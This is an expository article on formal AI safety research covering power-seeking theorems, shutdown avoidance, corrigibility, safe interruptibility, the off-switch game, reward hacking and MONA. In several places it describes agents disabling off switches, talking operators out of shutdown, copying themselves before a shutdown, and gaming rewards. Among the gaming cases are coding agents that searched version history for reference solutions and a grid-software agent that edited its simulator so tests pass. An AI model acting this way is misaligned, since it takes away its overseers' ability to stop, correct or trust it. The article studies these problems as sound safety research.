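Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to end state A. Right leads to a junction, where the agent chooses between end states B and C. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and we know nothing about its preferences, so we draw the three utilities independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best. Going right is optimal if the best is B or C, which has probability 2/3.

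Turner and colleagues do not need the random draw. They take any one utility function and consider every way of rearranging its values among the states, a set they call its orbit. With the values 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members:

| Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
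| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The proof relies on swapping the utilities of A and B. If left is best under a utility function, the swap makes right best. The swap never turns two different utility functions into the same one, so at least as many members of the orbit favour right as favour left. The remaining two members, in which C has the highest utility, also favour right.

In the general theorem, rewards depend only on the state, and the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless run, so only how often it visits each state in the long run matters. Suppose the agent has two groups of long-run options, and relabelling pairs of states turns the smaller group into part of the larger one. If the agent's remaining options involve different states from these two groups, every orbit contains at least as many reward functions that favour the larger group as favour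 the smaller one.

An MDP usually represents shutdown as a terminal state, which offers a single long-run option. Optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown if the agent could instead settle in at least two other states. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to one ending, while staying alive leaves thousands open. The same argument applies to any single place where an agent might stay forever, such as one spot on the floor. But a robot can cross that spot on its way elsewhere, whereas it can't leave the shutdown state.

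Discounting weakens the effect. If the agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and the reward for every state, including the junction, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then right is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6. This is 0.65 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the rewards of A and the junction, which are equally likely to be higher.

Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

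POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

The expectation is over reward functions, so the formula averages how well an agent could do from state s across many goals. It leaves out the reward R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, A has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state, because the agent has no other state to choose. The junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. With k end states to choose from, the power would be k/(k + 1).

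Gaining power and acting optimally usually go together, but not always. Power is an average over goals, so large gains for a few goals can raise it even if most goals gain nothing. The paper includes an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

The theorem concerns optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs and counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, so some rearrangements are more likely than others. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

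### What the utility depends on

In a variant, the agent also chooses between two follow-up actions on the left, both leading to A. If its utility depends on the end state, the probability that right is optimal stays the same. If its utility depends on the sequence of actions, each side has two possible sequences, and right is optimal with probability 1/2.

In later posts, Turner worked out the extent of this using an agent that flips pixels on a screen. A simpler example is a robot whose controller issues one of 16 commands at each of ten steps. Each command moves the robot to a different one of 16 rooms. Before the first step, the robot can allow someone to cut the power to its motors, after which the commands have no effect.

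| What the utility depends on | Possibilities without power | Possibilities with power | Share of the orbit that favours keeping power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| A sum of rewards for states | 1 state to stay in | 16 states to stay in | 16/17 |
| The whole sequence of states | 1 | 1.1 trillion | All but one in 1.1 trillion |
| The sequence of commands | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1/2 |

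Utilities over sequences of states give by far the strongest tendency to avoid shutdown, because a running robot has many more possible histories. A sum of state rewards gives a much weaker tendency, because the best plan is to stay in the best room. Turner suggested that an agent with a random utility over everything it observes might therefore be far more dangerous than one with a random reward function. If the utility depends on the commands, the tendency disappears, and optimal behaviour for a random utility looks like random twitching.

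So the prediction that agents avoid shutdown comes from restricting what their goals can be about, just as coherence constrained behaviour only once we fixed what the utility depends on. The theorem assumes that rewards depend only on states, but rewards in an ordinary MDP may also depend on actions. If the last reward in the small example depends on the follow-up action, the probability is 1/2 again.

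Chess programs give a practical example of goals about states. A program that scores positions with random numbers still plays better when it searches more moves ahead. A position with many legal moves leads to more random scores, and the best of many scores tends to be high. The program therefore favors positions where it has many moves, which is also a good strategy in chess.

### Retargetable and trained agents

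Few trained agents are optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It applies to any procedure that takes a list of numbers, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, whenever a list leads it to choose A, n different rearrangements of that list make it choose B, and different rearrangements never produce the same list, even from different starting lists. Then, in every orbit (all the rearrangements of a given list), at least n times as many lists lead to B as to A.

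In the small example, an agent that maximizes utility is 2-retargetable from left to right. But a procedure that picks an end state at random also goes right two-thirds of the time, without optimizing anything. A procedure that always goes left, whatever the utilities, isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the condition with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first room is hard to leave. The deep Q-network explores too little to leave the room under any reward, so changing the reward can't send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much better, can reach other rooms, and different item values would probably send it to different places. They expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable in general and so to have stronger tendencies to seek power, though they label this as speculation. They also say the results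 are no cause for concern if the agent's goals are aligned with human interests, and less cause if rearranging the numbers changes only immediate actions and not final outcomes.

Training also makes some goals more likely than others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Many reward functions still meet this condition, because rewards for states the agent never visited don't affect that behaviour.

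They then put the agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and let it choose between shutting down and continuing. Rewards are never negative. Shutdown gives its reward once, but the agent may be able to visit some other state repeatedly. If shutdown is optimal anyway, its reward must be higher than the repeatable state's, and swapping the two rewards makes continuing optimal. With n such repeatable states, continuing is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is 3/4 for n = 3.

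A state counts towards n only if the expected number of discounted visits exceeds 1. Suppose the agent first reaches a charging station on step 10 and stays there. The discounted number of visits is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is 3.87 at γ = 0.9 and 0.13 at γ = 0.7, so the station counts at 0.9 but not at 0.7. A more patient agent therefore has more reasons to avoid shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar's result depends heavily on two of the assumptions they list. They assume that training picks at random among the compatible goals. Under their construction, even an agent that accepted shutdown in a thousand training situations would be no more likely to accept it in a new one, because the new shutdown state has its own reward. But real networks usually generalize from similar cases. The result also depends on the sign of the rewards. If every further step gives a reward of −1 and shutdown gives 0, shutting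 down immediately is optimal.

Turner came to doubt the relevance of this research. In a 2023 note on *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, he called such work technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", arguing that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. He considered his work with Tadepalli more realistic.

### Objections to the counting argument

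*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, and Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish it. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

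Part of the objection is that "power" in the theorem means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wants to save whales would also seek. Avoiding shutdown is also different from disempowering anyone. An agent's tendency to avoid shutdown explains why it would be hard to stop if it were dangerous, but gives no reason to think it is dangerous in the first place.

Thorstad's most interesting objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. When left leads to a choice of five such states in the small example, it is optimal with probability 5/7. The counting argument then implies that designers can solve the shutdown problem by adding more Dreamland states. But if it seems obvious that a sensible agent would treat all these states alike, then counting states is not a good way to predict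 what the agent would do.

The second answer is more plausible, and it shows that using independent draws means assuming the agent might care about any difference between states. A courier that cares about parcels doesn't care about the differences between Dreamland states, but it does care about many differences between states of the world outside. We can still argue that it would avoid Dreamland, but the argument then depends on what its goals are likely to be about.

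Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its goals. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of this person's values favour a crime, and adding more crimes to the list increases that majority without making the person any more likely to commit one. Likewise, reasonably good training could be very unlikely to give an agent any of the rearranged values.

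In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence against Gallow and against Thorstad's earlier working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Gallow had found that random desires favour keeping choices open, preserving those desires and leaving less to chance, but found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list. Tarsney drops the assumption that utility is a discounted sum of rewards and considers decision trees with any utility over a finite set of outcomes. He concludes that power is useful for most goals in this setting too, but that we often can't say which of two options gives more power.

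An agent chooses between outcome A for certain and a coin toss between B and C. If the outcomes' utilities are 10, 6 and 0, four of the six ways of assigning them favour A, but if they are 10, 4 and 0, four of the six favour the coin toss. So we can't predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its utilities. By contrast, an option that lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent's goals. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. He does not defend the rest of the argument for catastrophe, and says he is unsure how much weight to give it.

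Some of the disagreement is about how strong the incentive to resist shutdown is. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to agents with almost any goal, concedes that we can't predict what agents will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its strength. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar argument from the sceptical side, saying that a prediction that agents will resist shutdown has to specify how they weigh self-preservation against their other goals. We can calculate this weighting for a particular reward function.

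### The price of disabling a switch

Suppose the courier robot is about to make a delivery that earns a reward of 10, with no discounting. There is a 0.2 probability that someone will press its off switch before it delivers, which takes it to a terminal state with reward 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected return is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it first disables the switch, which gives a reward of −c, its return is 10 − c. Disabling the switch therefore gives a higher expected return whenever c is less than 2.

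In general, it pays when

c < p(V_continue − V_stop)

where p is the probability of a stop and the two values are the expected returns after continuing and after stopping. The formula contains no reward for survival. The robot's only reason to protect itself is the delivery, and it would have the same reason with a final-state utility of 10 for Delivered and 0 for Off. If the rest of its run promised nothing but costs, it would pay to have someone press the switch.

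A designer can raise c by penalizing the robot for disabling the switch. A penalty of 3 is enough here, but a delivery worth 100 would need a penalty of more than 20. The penalty also covers only the actions the designer thought of. For example, it wouldn't apply to a robot that talks its operator out of pressing the switch, because the robot hasn't disabled anything.

Turner analysed a related problem in *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, where people want to redirect an agent rather than stop it. Suppose the courier must end its run at house A, B or C, and its reward depends only on the house. It can accept a correction that sends it to A, or disable the correction mechanism and go to any of the houses. Accepting gives R(A) and disabling gives the highest of the three rewards, so accepting is never strictly better. Accepting is as good as disabling for every possible correction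 only if all three houses have the same reward, in which case the courier has no goal.

The designer could give corrected arrivals a higher reward than uncorrected ones. But if the company doesn't plan to correct the robot, the robot has an incentive to manipulate the company into correcting it.

A goal defined on the whole trajectory avoids the impossibility. For example, the utility can be 0 if the robot ever disables the mechanism, and otherwise a positive number that depends on the final house. This fits the Markov Reward Theorem, because disabling can have a reward of 0 and a discount of 0, so that no later reward counts. Turner found this solution hacky, since it only rules out one named action. If manipulating the company and leaving it alone lead to the same house, both are still optimal.

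Turner had more hope for penalizing changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, measured against the ability it would have had if it had done nothing. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables its off switch has much more ability than this baseline, so it receives a large penalty. This helps only in a narrow range of situations, such as when an idle agent would soon be off anyway, and he does not regard it as a solution.

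### Compensation for being stopped

Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the incentive by compensating the agent for what it loses. If a stop gives the courier a reward of 10, the same as the delivery, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10. Disabling the switch is worth 10 − c, which is less than 10 for any positive cost c. In general, the compensation is V_continue − V_stop at the moment of the stop.

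The compensation has to be exactly right. If it is 9, the robot will still give up as much as 0.2 in reward to disable the switch, and if it is 11, the robot will give up as much as 0.8 to make sure someone presses it. To set the amount, the designer also needs to know the value function, which the learning is supposed to find.

Even exact compensation gives the robot no reason to keep its switch in working order. If a shortcut raises its total reward by 0.01 but breaks the switch, the robot takes the shortcut. A commenter on *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* proposed such compensation while discussing Turner's example, and conceded that the agent would be indifferent between manipulating people and leaving them alone.

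A compensated robot also plans as if no one will ever stop it. Suppose one plan is worth 10 but causes damage of 100 if someone interrupts it halfway, while a safe plan is worth 9. The compensation offsets every loss from stopping, including the damage, so the robot prefers the dangerous plan.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. People bring the robot in whenever it rains, so it may learn that working outside yields less reward. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it converges to behaviour that would be optimal without them.

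Suppose the courier robot has an outdoor route worth 10 and an indoor route worth 9. On 20% of outdoor runs, an operator overrides the robot and sends it home, with a reward of 0. Q-learning's updates assume the robot will take the best next action, whereas an alternative called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, including any the operator imposes.

| Learning method and record of the interruption | Learned value of the outdoor route | Route chosen |
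|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, interruption recorded as a changed action | 10 | Outdoor |
| Sarsa, interruption recorded as a changed action | 8 | Indoor |
| Q-learning, interruption recorded as a transition | 8 | Indoor |

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the interruptions leave it enough opportunity to try every action. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but they gave a modified version that is.

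The last row of the table shows the main weakness. If the MDP represents the off switch as a transition to a terminal state, Q-learning includes shutdown in its value estimates like any other event, and the agent learns to disable the switch if doing so gives up little enough reward. So the way the software records a stop determines whether it affects what the agent learns. Safe interruptibility also gives the agent no reason to preserve the switch.

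Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the MDP with a rule that can change the policy's action before the agent carries it out. They found that some common learning algorithms ignore these changes, while others learn to avoid the ones that reduce their reward. A method that scores whole policies by the return they collect favors policies that avoid such changes. The policy gradient methods used for language models also rely on the score of the finished run, so if developers score interrupted runs as failures, training makes the actions before the interruption less likely.

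In other cases, an agent that ignores changes to its actions can be dangerous. Suppose ice makes the robot slide into a canal on 20% of outdoor runs, and the software records each slide as a changed action. Q-learning then estimates the route's value as if there were no ice.

### Uncertainty about the reward

So far, the robot has lost something whenever a person stopped it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which the robot gains from being stopped. The robot wants what the person wants, but doesn't know whether the person would approve of its plan. Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which value is correct and will press the switch only if it is −20.

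| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry out the plan at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the plan and leave the switch working | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

The probability of a stop is still 0.2, but the robot would now lose 4 by disabling the switch, because a stop now provides information about the reward. If U is the value of the plan, leaving the switch alone is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0.

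This game is a simple case of an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot infers the function from what the person does, and it defers to the person because it still has something to learn about it. For the robot, this is a POMDP whose hidden state includes the reward function.

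The incentive depends on the person making few mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, leaving the switch alone is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 1/3. As the robot learns more, it tolerates fewer mistakes. Once it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and leaving the switch alone is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so acting at once is better even if the person errs just 2% of the time. A commenter on *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* considers this the most fundamental limitation of the approach, since learning removes the uncertainty that made the robot defer.

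That can do harm if the robot is wrong by then. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that an agent with a mistaken model of the reward can confidently ignore the switch. If it gives the person's true preferences a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will correct the error. The robot may also know things the person does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues found that even with a perfectly rational person and shared goals, the robot sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because the person might stop a good plan for lack of information.

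### No preference between runs of different lengths

Elliott Thornley proposes building agents whose preferences violate completeness. Stopping an agent early shortens its trajectory. Thornley's agents would have ordinary preferences between trajectories of the same length, but no preference between a shorter and a longer one. They would also never choose an option that is worse than another available option for every possible length.

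Suppose the courier can pay 1 to lower the probability of a stop from 0.2 to 0.01.

| Choice | Return if someone stops it | Return if nobody does | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Interfere with the switch | −1 | 9 | 8.9 |

An agent that maximizes expected return interferes with the shutdown switch. Thornley's agent instead compares its options separately for short runs and long runs. Interfering is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the switch alone. This holds however valuable the delivery is, whereas a valuable enough delivery would outweigh any fixed penalty for interfering.

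*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley et al., 2024) introduced a way to train such agents, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified version, an agent goes through two runs, chooses a short or long one each time, and can earn 1 per run for doing as well as possible at the chosen length. If the second run has the same length as the first, its reward is multiplied by 0.9. Always choosing the same length earns at most 1.9. Choosing one of each would earn up to 2, but the agent doesn't remember the first run, so it can't alternate on purpose. Its optimal policy is to toss a coin each time, which earns 1.95 on average. Thornley takes consistent random choice between two options as a sign that the agent has no preference between them.

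The first experiments used simple agents in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delays shutdown and collecting coins earns reward. The agents learned to choose randomly between run lengths and to collect coins effectively at each length. Later work by the group used deep reinforcement learning and tested the agents on unfamiliar grids. These agents were more effective at collecting coins for the length they chose than agents trained on an ordinary reward, by 11% with PPO and 18% with another actor–critic method. A fine-tuned language model also did as well as possible at each length, and it chose between lengths almost perfectly at random.

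These experiments measure how agents choose between run lengths. Concluding that the agents would accept shutdown depends on Thornley's theoretical argument, including its assumption that resisting shutdown requires giving something up. That assumption fails if the courier robot's fastest route happens to take it out of range of the off switch. The route is better for short and long runs alike, so the robot takes it and the switch stops working. The length of a run is also harder to define for software than for a robot in a grid. If an agent copies itself to another machine before someone shuts it down, whether its run has ended depends on the definition used.

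## What happens when the reward is misspecified

The courier's reward has so far included −4 for trampling the flowers. Suppose the company forgets about the flowers and rewards only delivery, still with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot now has a proxy reward, which is what a designer gives an agent in place of the reward they would give it if they could write it down.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
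|---|---|---|
| Always take the garden | 9 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 8.59 | 6.59 |
| Always take the path | 8.18 | 8.18 |

A robot can solve its MDP correctly and still trample the flowers on every round if its reward doesn't penalise this. This is a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high proxy reward through behaviour its designer would not want. Coding agents do it too. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that some agents trained with Agent Lightning, a system for training agents that use tools, searched the project's version history for the reference solution instead of writing the code themselves.

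### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however the optimization proceeds. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable, and an improvement in the proxy can never make the true return worse. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may ignore some distinctions as long as it reverses none. The courier's proxy fails this test, because switching from the path to the garden raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

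The example of a cleaning robot shows how easily a simplified reward fails. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a fixed reward for each one it cleans.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
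| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen |

Even the two safe proxies become unsafe if the robot can choose its actions at random. Under the first proxy, cleaning the attic 10% of the time and nothing otherwise scores 0.1, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0, but their true rewards are 0.1 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that in every MDP, when all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start of a run and remember the result. Suppose the true and proxy rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return. They then share a best policy and a worst one, and the agent can follow the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. For any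 other policy π, this mixture has the same true return as π at some λ = α and the same proxy return as π at some λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them has a higher return than π on one reward and a lower return on the other, which makes the pair hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

For memoryless policies, the proof instead uses the fact that a return is linear in the discounted visits to each state and action. The result also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies of a finite MDP. In such a set, every true reward has a non-constant unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward until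 two policies tie, and stopping before their order reverses.

The definition is strict, as Skalse et al. acknowledge. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if they disagree only about a policy that no learner would find. It also treats both directions of disagreement alike, although a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return is usually harmless. Hackability therefore means that optimization could go wrong, and how often it does is an empirical question. Skalse et al. cite Pan et al. (2022), who wrote proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

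*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability relative to a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if optimizing it gives a lower true return than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the earlier one and proves that its own method of repairing a proxy rules out hacking in this sense. The courier's proxy is still hackable if the reference policy is a coin toss, because optimizing the proxy lowers the true return from 6.59 to 5. It is not hackable if the reference policy always tramples the flowers, because the true return doesn't fall.

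### How much a safe proxy has to specify

A misspecified reward may cause only a small loss, such as trampled flowers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study when it leads to disaster and how much a designer would have to specify to prevent that.

In one model of reward misspecification, a policy π leads to outcome o with probability ρ(o | π). The true reward r∗ gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy reward r̂ without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns the environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

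Such rewards are called consequentialist because they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent produced it. An outcome can be a whole trajectory of observations rather than just a final state. If a camera films the flower bed, for example, a penalty for trampled flowers is consequentialist in this sense. Replacing a utility over final states with a sum of rewards along the observed path is therefore not enough to avoid the theorem.

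To define a catastrophe, they compare two kinds of ignorance:

- An uninformed policy reflects no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there. The best expected true reward from such a policy is V₀.
- An uninformed reward function reflects no such knowledge either, but a fully capable agent optimizes it. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary function of its camera images. The best expected true reward from this is V̄, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the result.

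In the cases of concern, V̄ and σ̄ are close to 0 and V₀ is well above 0, so a competent agent with an arbitrary goal does far more damage than an incompetent one. An expected true reward below the safety threshold V† counts as catastrophic, and V† lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

The last ingredient is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the proxy keeps the agent at or above the threshold, then

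I(r∗; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the least number of bits a designer would need to convey in a message of fixed length. On the right,

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are also independent of what the agent can attain.

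A toy example shows the reason for the bound. Each outcome has a 0.001 probability of being safe and a 0.001 probability of being attainable. Safe outcomes have reward 1, and all others have reward 0. A policy picked blindly leads to a safe outcome 95% of the time, and the threshold is 0.9.

We can generate the attainable outcomes by giving every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000, drawing one label, and keeping only the group of outcomes with that label. The designer has to fix the proxy before the draw and cannot predict which group will be drawn. The agent will end up at the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. To reach the threshold, an average of 90% of the 1,000 groups' highest-ranked outcomes must be safe.

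A proxy with no information about r∗ would pick a safe favourite with probability 0.001. Raising that probability to 0.9 in one group takes at least D(0.9 ‖ 0.001) = 8.5 bits. Because the groups don't overlap and the rewards are independent, information about one group gives none about another, so the 1,000 groups together require at least 1,000 × 8.5 = 8,500 bits. Concentrating the information on a few groups doesn't lower this total, since D is convex in its first argument.

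That bound is about a kilobyte, which any designer could supply. At an attainability of one in a billion, the bound is about a gigabyte. Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on how the numbers scale, and Marklund and colleagues think they scale badly. For a coding agent inside a company, an outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes as a contingency plan.

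Their more concrete example is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could penalize it, but they argue that nobody can list all the other ways to fail.

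### Optimizing a poor proxy a little

The same paper shows that a poor proxy can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. The agent starts from a uniform distribution P₀ over the best uninformed policies and shifts it to

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) e^(λf(π))

where f(π) is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the optimization pressure. This is the solution to the same kind of problem as the drift penalty in language model training, with λ in the role of 1/β. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can convey, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ for which the expected true reward exceeds V₀. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call the result Goldilocks' Law.

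In the proof, as λ rises from zero, the true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true value across the starting policies. If the proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus a lot of noise, this covariance is positive on average, so a little optimization tends to raise the true value.

Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 equally likely plans. Of these, 499 have a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 0.4, and 500 have a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 0.8. The remaining plan exploits a flaw and has a proxy value of 3 and a true value of −1.

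| Optimization pressure λ | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.84 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 85% | 2.71 | −0.74 |

The proxy value rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the proxy cannot tell when to stop. The theorem guarantees that a good λ exists for some proxy, but it does not show how to find one for the developer's own proxy.

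### How far the assumptions hold

The lower bound depends mainly on the assumption that rewards are independent between outcomes, so that learning the reward of one outcome gives the agent no information about any other. Ordinary rewards have far more structure. A reward of −4 for each trampling covers every run in which the robot crosses the flower bed, including runs nobody has imagined. Similarly, if people care about 30 features of an outcome, each present or absent, there are about a billion combinations. A designer would have to learn the reward of each combination separately if the rewards were independent, but needs only 30 numbers if the values of the features add up.

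Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem. They divide outcomes into cells, with the same reward for every outcome in a cell and independent rewards for different cells. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the highest attainability of any cell. They argue that this changes little, because a cell is no more attainable than a single outcome in it if the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are attainable together or not at all.

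The bound depends heavily on that last assumption. With the same toy numbers but 1,000 outcomes in each cell, the bound stays at 8,500 bits if attainability is all or nothing within a cell. If each outcome is attainable independently, at least one outcome in a cell is attainable with probability 0.63, and the bound falls to about 13 bits.

Real cases probably lie in between, but broad categories seem closer to the second. A robot can rarely reproduce an exact sequence of camera images, but it can almost always find some way to deliver the parcel without destroying the flowers. The theorems don't establish the paper's claim that its results apply to any objective that current industrial training produces, since reward models trained on human comparisons are useful because they generalize between outcomes.

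Relaxing independence doesn't make misspecification safe, because a designer who needs only 30 numbers can still leave one out. Skalse and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showing that optimizing a proxy that covers only some of the features people care about can push the true reward arbitrarily low, if each feature has diminishing returns and becomes harder to increase. This result seems a better reason to worry about ordinary reward functions than the bit count, because it doesn't require human values to be patternless.

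The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the exact optimum in an environment it knows completely, and that the proxy stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the agent acts, either by letting the designer correct it or by letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of, much as in an assistance game.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Marklund and colleagues contrast consequentialist objectives with deontological ones, which evaluate the agent's actions directly, as when a system is trained to imitate people. An imitator has no incentive to find an extreme strategy that nobody has shown it. For the same reason, it is unlikely to cure a disease that nobody knows how to cure, whereas a designer using an outcome-based reward only has to recognize the cure.

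Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a compromise. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent chooses the action that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In MDP terms the discount factor is 0, and approval replaces the value of the next state in the Bellman equation. At Depot, neither of the courier's moves earns any immediate proxy reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the proxy value of what follows, 9 by the garden and 8.18 by the path. Under MONA, the robot takes the path if the overseer thinks that setting out along the path is the better idea.

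The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a hack needs at least two steps to work. When a MONA agent takes an action, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because they don't enter its objective, so it gains nothing by setting up a hack to complete later. A courier trained this way would also have no incentive to disable its off switch to protect later deliveries. It would disable the switch only if that raised its immediate reward or approval.

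Approval need not make the agent less capable than its overseer. If r_A equals the expected optimal value of the next state, MONA finds an optimal policy. If r_A equals the next state's expected value under an expert's policy, choosing the best action is the improvement step of policy iteration, so the agent does at least as well as the expert. But these guarantees only cover performance on the reward used to compute the approval. If that reward is a flawed proxy, approval based on an accurate forecast of it also rewards exploiting the flaw.

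### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same step-by-step rewards for both.

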